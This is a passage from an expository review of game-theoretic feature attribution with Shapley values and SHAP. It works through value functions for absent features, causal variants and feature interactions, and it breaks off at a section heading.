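# Limitations of game-theoretic feature attribution and directions for research

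## How the Shapley value is used to explain a model

Feature attribution explains the output of a machine-learning model by dividing it among the model's input features. A model takes in features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and returns a number, such as a probability of disease. An attribution gives each feature a share of that number. Game-theoretic methods treat the features as players in a cooperative game, in which the players produce a sum together and must then split it. These methods usually split the output using the Shapley value, a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is the best-known family of such methods.

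Researchers disagree about how useful these explanations are. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that the explanations generally fail to serve their purpose, and recommend them only in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation. Much of the disagreement is about details of how the game works.

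### What an attribution is for

*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) uses the case of a Titanic passenger to show what an attribution adds to a prediction. Passengers had a 32% chance of survival on average, but a simple classifier predicts 67% for this one. According to the attribution, being female accounts for the whole increase, while travelling third class and being an adult both lower the chance, the latter only slightly. Readers who know something about the disaster can check this explanation against what they know. Štrumbelj and Kononenko also had medicine in mind, where practitioners are reluctant to rely on machine-learning models even when the models perform better.

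The Titanic classifier is a Naive Bayes model, which multiplies together the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and each feature's contribution is its term in that sum. Most models can't be written as a sum like this, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko wanted a method that works on any classifier. Users would then not have to learn a new kind of explanation each time a better model replaced the old one.

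Attribution is fairly narrow in scope. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes it from explanation in general, which can also involve pointing to similar cases or describing what would have changed the outcome. The paper also distinguishes it from causal analysis, which examines what would happen if somebody intervened on a feature in the world.

### From a prediction to a game

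A player is any unit that receives a share of the output. In a table the players are usually the columns, in an image they can be regions, and in a sentence they can be words. A coalition is a subset of the players, here the features treated as known. The value function v(S) gives the model's output when only the features in coalition S are present. Most models cannot accept incomplete input, so the analyst must choose what replaces an absent feature, and there are several competing methods for doing so. A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in v when that player joins it.

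Take a model with two features,

f(a, b) = 10 + 4a + 2b + 6ab,

and ask why it returns 22 at a = b = 1 when it returns 10 at a = b = 0. If an absent feature takes the value 0, the four coalitions have these values: 10 with neither feature present, 14 with a alone, 12 with b alone and 22 with both. There are 12 units to divide. How many of them a brings in depends on whether it joins before or after b, and the Shapley value averages over the two possibilities.

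| Order of joining | a adds | b adds | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 14 − 10 = 4 | 22 − 14 = 8 | 12 |
| b, then a | 22 − 12 = 10 | 12 − 10 = 2 | 12 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 7 | 5 | 12 |

The shares are 7 for a and 5 for b, and the model's formula shows why. The term 4a belongs to a and the term 2b to b. The term 6ab is an interaction, a part of the output that the features produce only jointly, and whichever feature joins last receives all 6 of it. Each feature is last in half of the orders, so each receives an average of 3. This equal split comes from the averaging and not from anything in the model. Someone who saw only the shares could not tell that the features produced half of the 12 units jointly.

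Removing one feature at a time from the full input works less well than the Shapley value. It credits a with 10 and b with 8, a total of 18, when there are only 12 units to explain. Štrumbelj and Kononenko give a starker example, in which a classifier computes "x OR y" and both inputs are 1. Hiding either input leaves the result at 1, so removing features one at a time gives neither input any credit. The Shapley value avoids this problem by considering every coalition. If an unknown input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected result is 3/4 when neither input is known and 1 when at least one is known. The first input to join adds 1/4 and the second adds nothing, so each receives 1/8 when averaged over the two orders.

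### The formula

With n players there are n! orders in which they can join. Write P(i, π) for the set of players who come before player i in the order π. The Shapley value of player i is then

φᵢ = (1/n!) × the sum, over all orders π, of [v(P(i, π) ∪ {i}) − v(P(i, π))].

In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) describes the Shapley value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random", with all orderings of the players equally likely.

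Many orders place the same set of players ahead of i, and grouping them gives an equivalent form. A coalition S with s members comes immediately before player i in s!(n − s − 1)! of the orders: arrange the members of S, then place i, then arrange everyone else. Hence

φᵢ = the sum, over all coalitions S without i, of [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the weights with a three-player game. Alone, players 1, 2 and 3 earn 7, 11 and 14. Players 1 and 2 together earn 18, players 1 and 3 earn 21, players 2 and 3 earn 23, and all three earn 25. Player 1 therefore adds 7 alone, 7 when joining either of the others, and 2 when joining both. The weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of two. Player 1's Shapley value is 32/6, or about 5.3,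 which is also the average of what player 1 adds across all six orders in which the players can join. Players 2 and 3 receive 50/6 and 68/6, and the three shares add up to 25. The number of coalitions doubles with every player added, so exact calculation soon requires a lot of computation.

### The four axioms

Averaging over orders may look like one reasonable procedure among many. The case for it rests on four conditions, or axioms, which one might want any division to meet:

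- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(all) minus v(none), so that nothing is left over and nothing counts twice. Some papers on attribution call this completeness.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them receive equal shares.
- Null player: a player who never changes the value of any coalition receives zero.
- Additivity: the shares in the sum of two games are the sums of the shares in each. If a model adds up the outputs of many decision trees, for instance, one can explain each tree separately and add the results.

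The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies all four axioms. Shapley needed only three because his version of efficiency implies the null-player condition, as the entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics makes clear. His version requires the members of any coalition that captures all the value in the game to share all of that value. Adding an idle player to such a coalition leaves its total unchanged, so the idle player must get nothing.

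Sarpong and Commey sketch the proof of uniqueness, which is short enough to carry out on the example above. Leaving aside the constant 10, the game is a sum of three simpler games. In the game that pays 4 whenever a is present, b is a null player, so by efficiency a receives all 4. In the game that pays 2 whenever b is present, b receives 2 for the same reason. In the game that pays 6 only when both are present, a and b are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency each receives 3. Additivity then gives 4 + 3 = 7 for a and 2 + 3 = 5 for b. Any value function with a finite number of players can be split in the same way into games that each pay a fixed amount, possibly negative, when all the players in a particular set are present. The other axioms determine what each player receives in these games, and additivity then determines what each receives in the original game.

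The theorem fixes how to divide the total once someone has chosen v, the worth of each coalition, but it places no restriction on that choice. Researchers disagree about whether these are the right axioms for explaining a model, as opposed to sharing out money.

### From economics to SHAP

*A value for n-person games* (1953) introduced the Shapley value to measure what taking part in a game is worth to a player, not to explain models. Without such a measure, game theory could not handle situations in which one game depends on another. Shapley took three assumptions from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory: players can measure utility objectively and transfer it to one another, games are cooperative, and the function v represents a game adequately. His 1967 examples are small economies. In one, some traders own right gloves and others own left gloves, and a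 pair sells for a dollar. The value rewards scarcity, much as bargaining would, so when the market has one right glove and two left gloves, the owner of the right glove receives 2/3 of a dollar and each of the others receives 1/6.

When the predictors in a regression are correlated, the estimated coefficients can be misleading, and a useful predictor can even appear to make a negative contribution. Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001) applied the Shapley value to this problem in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach* to obtain consistent measures of importance. In their game, as Kumar and colleagues describe it, v(S) is R², the proportion of variance that a linear model explains when it uses only the predictors in S.

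Štrumbelj and Kononenko explained individual predictions rather than the model as a whole. In earlier work they had retrained the classifier for every subset of features. Their 2010 method trains it once and averages its output over the possible values of the absent features, treating all values as equally likely. They also added a sampling procedure so that users don't have to evaluate every subset. By 2014 they had a version that also handled regression models.

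The name SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who had published a shorter forerunner, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016). Their starting point was to view an explanation as a model in its own right, with the form

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ,

where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. They showed that six existing methods all produce explanations of this form. Three of them used Shapley values already. The others were LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input in question, and two methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, that pass scores backwards through the layers of a neural network.

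Lundberg and Lee then proved that, for a given treatment of absence, only the Shapley values meet three requirements. The explanation must match the model's output at the input in question. Features missing from that input must get no credit. And if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every coalition, that feature's share must not fall, a property they call consistency. Any method of the same form that departs from the Shapley values must fail to match the output or violate consistency. This counted against LIME as people then used it, because its weights were heuristic. Lundberg and Lee acknowledge that Shapley values had been used to explain predictions before their 2017 paper. They contributed the common framework, the theorem for it, and faster ways of estimating the values.

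### One prediction or a whole model

The Titanic example and SHAP are local, meaning they explain one output for one input. Lipovetsky and Conklin's method is global, since it summarises each predictor's contribution to the model across a dataset. Both use the same formula but apply it to different games, and simple averaging is not a safe way to convert one kind of result into the other.

In a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee's method gives each feature its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. These differences cancel across the dataset, so every feature's mean share is exactly zero, however heavily the model relies on it. A global measure therefore needs to divide a different quantity. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) introduced SAGE, which divides up the model's predictive performance.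 It defines the value of a coalition by how well the model predicts with only those features. Applying SHAP to the model's error on each case and averaging can give similar results, but it takes more computation because it involves explaining every prediction individually.

### Three choices behind every attribution

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, work by simulating the removal of features. The methods differ in how they remove features, which model behaviour they examine and how they summarise the effects. After choosing which output to explain, anyone using a game-theoretic attribution must still decide what the players are, what it means for a player to be absent and how to divide the total among them.

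Kumar and colleagues add a redundant copy of a feature to show that the choice of players matters. Suppose the table in the earlier example contains b twice, as columns b and c, and that knowing either copy amounts to knowing b. The model's predictions on real data stay the same, but the share of a rises from 7 to 8, while b and c receive 2 each, for a total of 4 instead of the 5 that b received alone. The figure an auditor gets for b therefore depends on how the table is laid out.

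How a feature's absence is defined matters at least as much. Against a baseline of a = 1, b = 0, the same prediction of 22 leaves 8 units to explain, all of which go to b and none to a. There are also alternatives to the Shapley value for dividing the total. The Banzhaf value, for example, gives every coalition equal weight. In the three-player game of Rozemberczki and colleagues, it would award 5.75, 8.75 and 11.75, which add up to 26.25, although there are only 25 units to share.

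Most of the research that follows from this would change one choice at a time. Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by recombining the options in their framework, but the framework does not treat the selection of players as a separate dimension. Experiments that regroup or duplicate features while holding everything else fixed would therefore be useful. These experiments would be easier to compare if researchers stated all their choices, as Sarpong and Commey ask them to do in their reporting checklist.

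## How to leave a feature out of a model

A trained model needs a value for every feature, so an analyst who wants v(S) must supply values for the features outside S. Retraining the model on only the features in S, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko did at first, avoids this problem, but the attributions then describe a family of models instead of the one in use. With a single fixed model, the analyst has to choose how to fill in the missing values, and that choice can determine which features receive any credit.

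### Three definitions of absence

Three value functions are common. Let x be the input to explain, r a fixed reference input, and X a random row of the data.

- Baseline: v(S) = f(x on S, r elsewhere). Absent features take the values of the reference input.
- Interventional, also called marginal: v(S) = E[f(x on S, X elsewhere)]. Absent features take their values from random rows, without regard to the present features, and v(S) is the average output.
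- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X = x on S]. This is the average output over rows that agree with x on every feature in S.

Suppose the row describes a 16-year-old pupil and income is absent. A baseline method might fill in zero. An interventional method fills in the incomes of everyone in the data, including surgeons and pensioners, while a conditional method uses only the incomes of people who match the pupil on the features that are present.

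Averaging the baseline version over many reference inputs from the data gives the interventional version. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) call this the random-baseline approach in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Sarpong and Commey note that the interventional and conditional versions agree when the features are independent, and in general only then.

Attributions also depend on smaller choices, such as whether an interventional method takes all the absent values from one row or draws each column separately. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of f = x1·x2, where the two features are bits that are always equal and are 1 half of the time. The average output is 0.5 if the method draws whole rows and 0.25 if it draws the columns separately, so the difference to explain at (1, 1), where f = 1, is 0.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

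Users of SHAP software may not know whether it computes the conditional or the interventional version. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function. But their general-purpose estimator, KernelSHAP, assumes that features are independent and fills in absent ones from the training data (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019, *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*). It therefore computes the interventional version. Tree SHAP, an estimator for models built from decision trees, is harder to classify. Kumar and colleagues list its original version as conditional, but Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, found that its results roughly track the interventional ones. A later version of Tree SHAP is explicitly interventional.

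According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026), the interventional version now dominates, and the most widely used open-source packages compute it. The package *shapr* (2025), for R and Python, computes conditional values instead. Two analysts who both report "SHAP values" may therefore have computed Shapley values for different games.

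### One model, three answers

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a tiny model to show how far the answers can diverge. The model returns its first feature, f(x1, x2) = x1, and the second feature is always a copy of the first. Both are fair bits, so half of the rows are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). At the input (1, 1), the coalitions have these values:

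| Features present | Baseline (0, 0) | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shares of x1 and x2 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

The interventional and conditional columns differ only when x2 is present alone. In the data, x2 = 1 guarantees x1 = 1, so the conditional output is 1. An interventional method draws x1 independently of x2 and gets an average output of 0.5, which requires running the model on (0, 1), an input that never occurs. The baseline shares add up to 1 because they are measured from an output of 0 rather than from the average output.

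The conditional value function gives x2 credit even though the model doesn't use it. This doesn't violate the null-player axiom, which concerns a feature's effect on the game's value rather than on the model's output. In the conditional game, adding x2 to the empty coalition raises the value from 0.5 to 1, so x2 isn't a null player. Janzing and colleagues and Sundararajan and Najmi make this point and count it against the conditional value function.

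The interventional and baseline answers describe the code correctly and the conditional one does not, because the program never uses x2.

The conditional share is more useful for finding proxy variables. Suppose x2 records membership of a protected group and x1 is a postcode area that matches it exactly. A lender who uses only x1 treats the two groups just as differently as one who uses x2. The interventional share for x2 is zero, which is correct because the program doesn't use x2, but an auditor can't detect the proxy from it. From the conditional share of 0.25, the auditor can see that group membership carries information about the prediction. Kumar and colleagues mention redlining, in which lenders turn people away by neighbourhood, as the classic case.

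Even for this task, conditional shares can mislead. They would still be 0.25 each if the model returned x2, or the average of x1 and x2, instead of x1, so they can't show which column the model uses. They also shrink as more columns carry the same information. With ten identical columns, each would receive 0.05, and an auditor might dismiss a perfect proxy as unimportant. Computing both versions helps because if a feature has a conditional share but no interventional share, its information reaches the output through other columns.

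### The dilemma

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the interventional and conditional value functions a catch-22. Interventional methods run the model on off-distribution inputs, which combine feature values that do not occur together in real data. In their example, two features, x1 and x2, have standard normal distributions, and an analyst adds a third, x3 = x1·x2. To value the coalition of x1 and x2, an interventional method keeps those two values and draws x3 independently of them. The model might then be run on x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and x3 = −2, which is unlike anything in its training data.

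A short calculation shows how much this can matter. Assume that x1 and x2 are independent. The formulas x3, x1·x2 and 2·x3 − x1·x2 agree on every possible row of this table, because x3 always equals x1·x2. At (1, 1, 1) each returns 1, compared with an average of 0. Their interventional shares are nevertheless quite different:

| Formula | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x1·x2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
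| 2·x3 − x1·x2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 2 |

The conditional shares are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 for all three formulas. Knowing x3 is enough to determine the output, so x3 adds 1 unless x1 and x2 have both already joined. This happens in four of the six orders, which gives x3 its share of 2/3. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues state the general principle that two models that agree everywhere on the data have the same conditional shares, because the conditional value function evaluates them only there.

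It is fair to describe these three programs differently if the aim is to describe the code and a person wrote the formula. In a neural network, however, the behaviour on impossible inputs is mostly an accident of how the network extrapolates. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues compared two networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 and agree on 98.5% of census records. The interventional share of sex is zero for one of them, while the conditional shares are similar for both. Dependence on off-distribution behaviour also lets people deliberately produce misleading explanations.

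Conditional methods avoid impossible inputs but need a model of the data. Each coalition of features has its own conditional distribution, which the analyst usually has to estimate because the model being explained doesn't provide it. This also makes conditional values harder to compute.

The results also depend on which columns the analyst includes, as the earlier example with a duplicated column showed. The effect is larger when the whole output is an interaction. Suppose f = A·B, where A and B are independent with an average of zero, and we want to explain the output at (1, 1). If either is absent, the expected output is 0, so A and B split the credit equally, 1/2 each. Suppose we then add a column C, an exact copy of B. Under the conditional value function, A with either B or C gives an expected output of 1. A adds 1 whenever it isn't first to join, which happens in four of the six orders.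 B adds 1 only in the order A, B, C, and C only in the order A, C, B. The shares become 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C.

The model's predictions have not changed, but A has gone from equal importance to twice the importance of B and C combined. The interventional shares change less here. A's share is 1/2 whether the model multiplies A by B alone or by the average of B and C, although in the second case the other half is split between B and C.

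### The case for intervention and for baselines

Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional value function on causal grounds. They distinguish a real attribute, such as a person's age, from the number entered into the model. The model's inputs cause its output, regardless of how the real attributes affect one another. The interventional value function is the model's average output when somebody sets some inputs by hand and lets the rest vary as they usually do, so finding it requires no knowledge of causes outside the model. On this view, KernelSHAP computes the right quantity but has been described incorrectly, and attempts to bring it closer to the conditional definition make it worse.

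They also compared the two versions on linear models, where they took a feature's true share to be its coefficient times its distance from the average. The interventional estimates came closer to this, both on simulated data and on readings from smartphone sensors. This doesn't show that the interventional version is better, because for a linear model that product is exactly what the interventional value function gives. Aas and colleagues find that KernelSHAP, which ignores dependence between features, can be far off, but they treat the conditional values as the true ones, so their comparison favors the conditional version from the start.

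Sundararajan and Najmi support their objections with examples that are harder to dismiss. In one, the model is f = 100x + y and the data consist of the rows (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) in equal numbers. Raising y from 0 to 1 while x stays at 1 increases the output from 100 to 101, but the conditional share of y falls from about 16 to about −8. This happens because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, so y gets credit for indicating the value of x, which affects the output far more. A reader who took the share to describe the effect of y would wrongly conclude that raising y lowers the output.

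Their other main objection is about sparse data. If each of a person's values occurs nowhere else in the data, any single feature identifies that person's row. Whichever feature joins first receives all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature an equal share whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi tried this on records of 442 diabetes patients with a linear model that ignores seven of the ten features. All seven received non-zero conditional shares, and adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would give all ten features identical shares. Counting similar rows as matches reduces the problem, but the shares then depend on how similar the rows have to be. The weakness comes from estimating the distributions by exact matching, not from the conditional definition itself, but it shows that the shares depend heavily on the estimate.

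Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a single baseline, partly because the user can choose it to suit the question. For example, an applicant who was refused a loan can't become younger but may be able to get a diploma. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age receives no credit and the explanation covers only features that the applicant can change. But someone has to pick the baseline, and readers have to keep it in mind when they interpret the shares. When no single baseline is the obvious choice, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest averaging over many. A baseline method can also create off-distribution inputs, since it mixes values from two rows.

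### The case for conditioning

Aas and colleagues want v(S) to represent the prediction when one knows only the features in S. The conditional expectation is the guess that minimises the expected squared error in that situation. They add that independent features are very rare in real data, and that ignoring dependence can produce very wrong explanations even for a simple linear model. *InstaSHAP* (2025) makes the related criticism that baseline and interventional methods give too much weight to a model's algebra and too little to the statistics of the data.

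The best evidence for conditioning comes from an experiment by Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues in which the right explanation is known. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features. In 99% of the points, every feature is a noisy reading of the same hidden bit. The other 1% are outliers, in which the first five features follow the opposite bit. A standard outlier detector identified the outliers with 100% accuracy, so an explanation of an outlier should give the five largest shares to the first five features.

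About a quarter of the interventional explanations failed this test when there was very little noise, and two-thirds failed at the highest noise level. The conditional explanations failed far less often. The interventional method combines values from different points, which creates new outliers when those points have different hidden bits. This is a real failure rather than a difference of definition, because there is a clear answer here to which features make a point unusual. The conditional method had an advantage it would lack in practice, since the researchers knew the exact distributions and didn't have to estimate them.

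In another experiment, they trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict from ten yes-or-no features whether people had taken LSD. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and used the accuracy of these forests as the value function. The resulting shares agreed with the original forest's conditional shares, averaged over the data. Conditional shares can therefore show how informative each feature is about the outcome, at least when the model is good, but this is different from describing how the model arrives at its output.

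Researchers can estimate the conditional distributions in several ways. Aas and colleagues fit a normal distribution or weight the training rows by their similarity to the input. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues trained a generative model to fill in the absent features, and also trained a network to predict v(S) directly. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large models pretrained for tabular data. Better estimates would reduce the errors caused by sparse data, but the copied bit would still receive credit because the distributions in that example are already exact.

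### Adding causal knowledge

Conditional shares treat a cause and its effect alike. If age influences education and both predict income, they share the credit for whatever information they have in common. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, drop the symmetry axiom so that the analyst can decide which feature gets that credit. They average only over orders in which known causes join before their effects, rather than over every possible order. A cause then receives credit for everything it reveals about the output, and an effect only for what it adds. The shares still satisfy efficiency, additivity and the null-player axiom.

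They applied this to census data, placing age, sex, native country and race before eight other features such as marital status and occupation. Sex had a fairly small ordinary share but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict several of the later features. The analyst can also reverse the order to test for discrimination. In a simulated admissions process, men get in more often only because more women apply to the competitive department. If department is always added before gender, gender's share falls to zero. The share is not zero when the simulation also includes unrecorded referrals that favour men. This test assumes that gender may fairly affect admission through choice of department, which the analyst has to decide on other grounds.

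Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep the symmetry axiom and change the value function instead. Their v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X = x on S)] is the expected output after someone sets the features in S to their observed values in the real world. Changing a feature this way changes its effects but not its causes. Janzing and colleagues also use an intervention, but on the program's inputs rather than on the person or object they describe. For example, if someone could make it summer, the temperature would rise, but typing "summer" into a program leaves the temperature column unchanged.

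The copied-bit example shows how the methods differ. The model still returns x1. Each cell gives the shares of x1 and x2 for one possible reason why the two always match.

| Method | x1 causes x2 | x2 causes x1 | Hidden common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
| Conditional | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Asymmetric | 0.5 and 0 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
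| Causal | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.5 and 0 |

When x1 and x2 share a hidden common cause, neither feature comes before the other, so the asymmetric method gives the same answer as the conditional method and credits x2. Heskes and colleagues consider this a mistake, because setting x2 would not change x1. When x2 causes x1, the asymmetric method gives all the credit to x2 as the root cause, while the causal method divides it between the two features. Heskes and colleagues accept that either answer could be preferable, depending on context.

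Another test of the method used bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On both 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13 degrees and the model predicted a little over 6,000 rentals. The interventional shares are similar for the two predictions and attribute them mainly to temperature. But 13 degrees is warm for December, and the prediction was high for that month and low for October. The asymmetric shares put most of the weight on season, while the causal shares put weight on both season and temperature.

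These methods require causal knowledge. Asymmetric values need at least a partial order of causes and effects. Causal values also require the analyst to specify whether features tied in that order influence each other or have a common cause. In the bicycle example, the researchers placed the long-term trend first, then the season and then the weather. Frye, Rowat and Feige warn that false causal assumptions would cancel the benefits of their method, and they want an expert to check the assumptions. Kumar and colleagues regard the sensitivity to such assumptions as a significant limitation.

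Asymmetric values can be unstable even when the analyst's assumptions are harmless. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two independent bits is 1. When the model returns 1, each bit's share is 1/4. If the analyst declares that the first bit precedes the second but has no causal effect on it, the shares change to 0 for the first bit and 1/2 for the second. Under causal values, both shares stay at 1/4.

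### Ruling out impossible inputs

Analysts often know which combinations of values are impossible even when they don't know what causes what. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) takes this knowledge from databases, where the value in one column may determine the value in another. In its loan example, each age belongs to exactly one life stage. KernelSHAP doesn't use this rule, so it may combine an applicant's age of 35 with the life stage "older" from a 63-year-old. RelShap uses only combinations that the rules allow. For one rejected applicant, KernelSHAP ranks life stage first, with a share of 0.23, while RelShap gives it zero and ranks age first. Both calculations are exact, so sampling error doesn't explain the difference.

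Lee and colleagues then built a formula that depends only on whether age is above 50, unless age and life stage contradict each other, when it adds a term based on life stage. No real row triggers the extra term, so age should rank first. Contradictions arose in 31.8% of the coalitions that KernelSHAP evaluated, compared with 4.8% for a method that estimates the conditional distributions and 5.1% for ManifoldShap, which keeps to an estimated region of realistic data. RelShap had none and was the only method that always ranked age first. The test favours RelShap, since the extra term applies only when inputs break the rule that RelShap enforces, but it also shows that a small share of impossible inputs can distort an explanation.

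RelShap is less demanding than the causal methods, but it rules out only impossible combinations of features, not unlikely ones. By default it draws absent features much as an interventional method does, so with a table of heights and weights it could still produce very implausible combinations. It also doesn't settle whether unused features should get credit. In the copied-bit example, a rule that the two columns must match gives each column 0.25, the same as the conditional method. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method treats its rules as correct, so a false rule found by chance in a small dataset would affect the explanations. They have not yet tested whether people find the results more useful.

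Future experiments should decide what the right answer is before choosing a value function, for instance by planting a proxy variable in the data or a known dependence in the code. They should then test which method helps people find it. Researchers should also give these methods slightly wrong distributions, causal orders and database rules to measure how quickly the explanations get worse.

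## Non-linear models and interactions between features

Even after an analyst has defined what it means for a feature to be absent, the Shapley value discards information, because it reduces the 2ⁿ coalition values of an n-player game to n shares. Nothing that matters is lost if the features do not interact, but if they do, models that behave very differently can produce identical shares.

### A linear model and a product

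Take a linear model, f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ, with independent features. The term of an absent feature contributes its average, so

v(S) = β₀ + the sum of βⱼxⱼ over the features in S + the sum of βⱼE[Xⱼ] over the others.

In a linear model, adding feature i to the set of present features changes only that feature's term, from βᵢE[Xᵢ] to βᵢxᵢ. Its marginal contribution is therefore βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]) whichever features are already present, and its Shapley value, the average over all orders, is the same. Under the interventional value function, this also holds for dependent features, because the present features don't affect the averages used for the absent ones.

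Kumar and colleagues contrast this with a product of independent features that each have mean zero. For f = x₁x₂x₃, the output at the input (10, 0.1, 1) is 1. If any feature is absent, the expected output includes a factor of zero, so v(S) is 0 for every coalition except the full one. Only the last feature to join adds anything, and each feature is last in a third of the orders, so each receives 1/3, whatever its size. The shares are the same at (100, 0.1, 0.1) and at (−10, −0.1, 1).

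Kumar and colleagues compare this with a crude rule that gives every relevant feature an equal share. That rule would be a poor choice for a linear model, but for this product the Shapley value gives the same attributions.

The equal split has some justification, since the output requires all three features and doubling any one of them doubles it. But the equal shares don't show that adding 1 to x₂ raises the output from 1 to 11, while adding 1 to x₁ raises it only to 1.1.

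The example also relies on the averages being zero. If each feature averages 1 instead, the average output is 1, which equals the output for this input, so the shares must sum to zero. x₁ adds 9 if it joins before x₂ and 0.9 if it joins after, so its share is 4.95, while the share of x₂ is −4.95 and that of x₃ is 0. The shares now depend on the sizes of the features, although the model and the input are the same.

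### Möbius coefficients

Both results become clear when the game is a sum of separate pieces. The Möbius coefficient of a coalition, which game theorists call the Harsanyi dividend, is the amount it adds beyond what all its smaller subsets add:

m(S) = the sum, over all subsets T of S, of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T),

where |S| is the number of members of S. In the earlier example, f = 10 + 4a + 2b + 6ab, the values were 10 with neither feature, 14 with a, 12 with b and 22 with both. The coefficient of a is 14 − 10 = 4, that of b is 12 − 10 = 2, and that of the pair is 22 − 14 − 12 + 10 = 6. Adding up the coefficients of all the subsets of S, including 10 for the empty set, gives back v(S).

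These coefficients are the fixed payments in the earlier uniqueness proof, which the members of each set share equally. Hence, if one accepts symmetry and additivity as premises,

φᵢ = the sum, over all coalitions S that contain i, of m(S)/|S|.

This gives 4 + 6/2 = 7 for a and 2 + 6/2 = 5 for b. In the linear model, every set of two or more features has a coefficient of zero, so there is nothing to split. In the zero-mean product, only the full set of three features has a non-zero coefficient, and each feature gets a third of it.

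*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) uses this formula to describe what we can't learn from the shares. For instance, 10 + 7a + 5b has no interactions but has the same shares as the example above. A feature's share can also be zero because its interactions have opposite signs and cancel out. In f = 6ab − 6ac, with all inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, the share of a is 3 − 3 = 0. Yet if c were 0, changing a from 0 to 1 would raise the output by 6.

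The interaction reported for a model also depends on how absence is defined. With a baseline of a = 1, b = 0, the four values in the first example become 14, 14, 22 and 22, and the coefficient of the pair is 22 − 14 − 22 + 14 = 0. The interaction disappears because a is already 1 when b joins.

### Models without interactions

Shapley values can isolate each feature's contribution in a non-linear model if the features do not interact in the model. A generalised additive model (GAM) adds up one function per feature, f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), and each function can have any shape. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that under the interventional value function, a feature's Shapley value is the value of its own function minus that function's average, however the features depend on one another. Under the conditional value function, the result requires the features to be independent.

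They checked this by training a GAM on travel survey data and running the standard KernelSHAP software on the model. For the feature they plotted, the estimated shares lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

The result extends to models with interactions. A GAM of order n has terms with up to n features each. Bordt and von Luxburg define n-Shapley values, which assign a score to every set of up to n features. These are the ordinary Shapley values when n = 1 and the Möbius coefficients when n equals the number of features. If a model is a GAM of order n, its n-Shapley values recover its terms exactly. If the model has interactions among more than n features, the scores of smaller sets include the effects of those interactions.

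A common chart shows this folding by plotting a feature's Shapley value against the feature's value for many inputs. In a GAM, the points form a clean curve. Interactions scatter them because the Shapley value then also depends on the other features. For one classifier that predicts income, the scatter for age shrank as n rose and disappeared at n = 10, the total number of features.

For tabular data, one response to the problem is to use a GAM. Bordt and von Luxburg compared GAMs with boosted trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers on four small datasets. The GAMs were fairly accurate, though on the more complex datasets some model with interactions usually did slightly better. The nearest-neighbour classifiers relied on very large interactions and still tended to be less accurate than the GAMs. However, a nearest-neighbour prediction is easy to explain by showing the similar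 cases behind it. Strong interactions therefore make an attribution less informative but do not necessarily make the model hard to understand. GAMs are less of an option for language, because the meaning of a word depends so much on the words around it.

### Scores for sets of features

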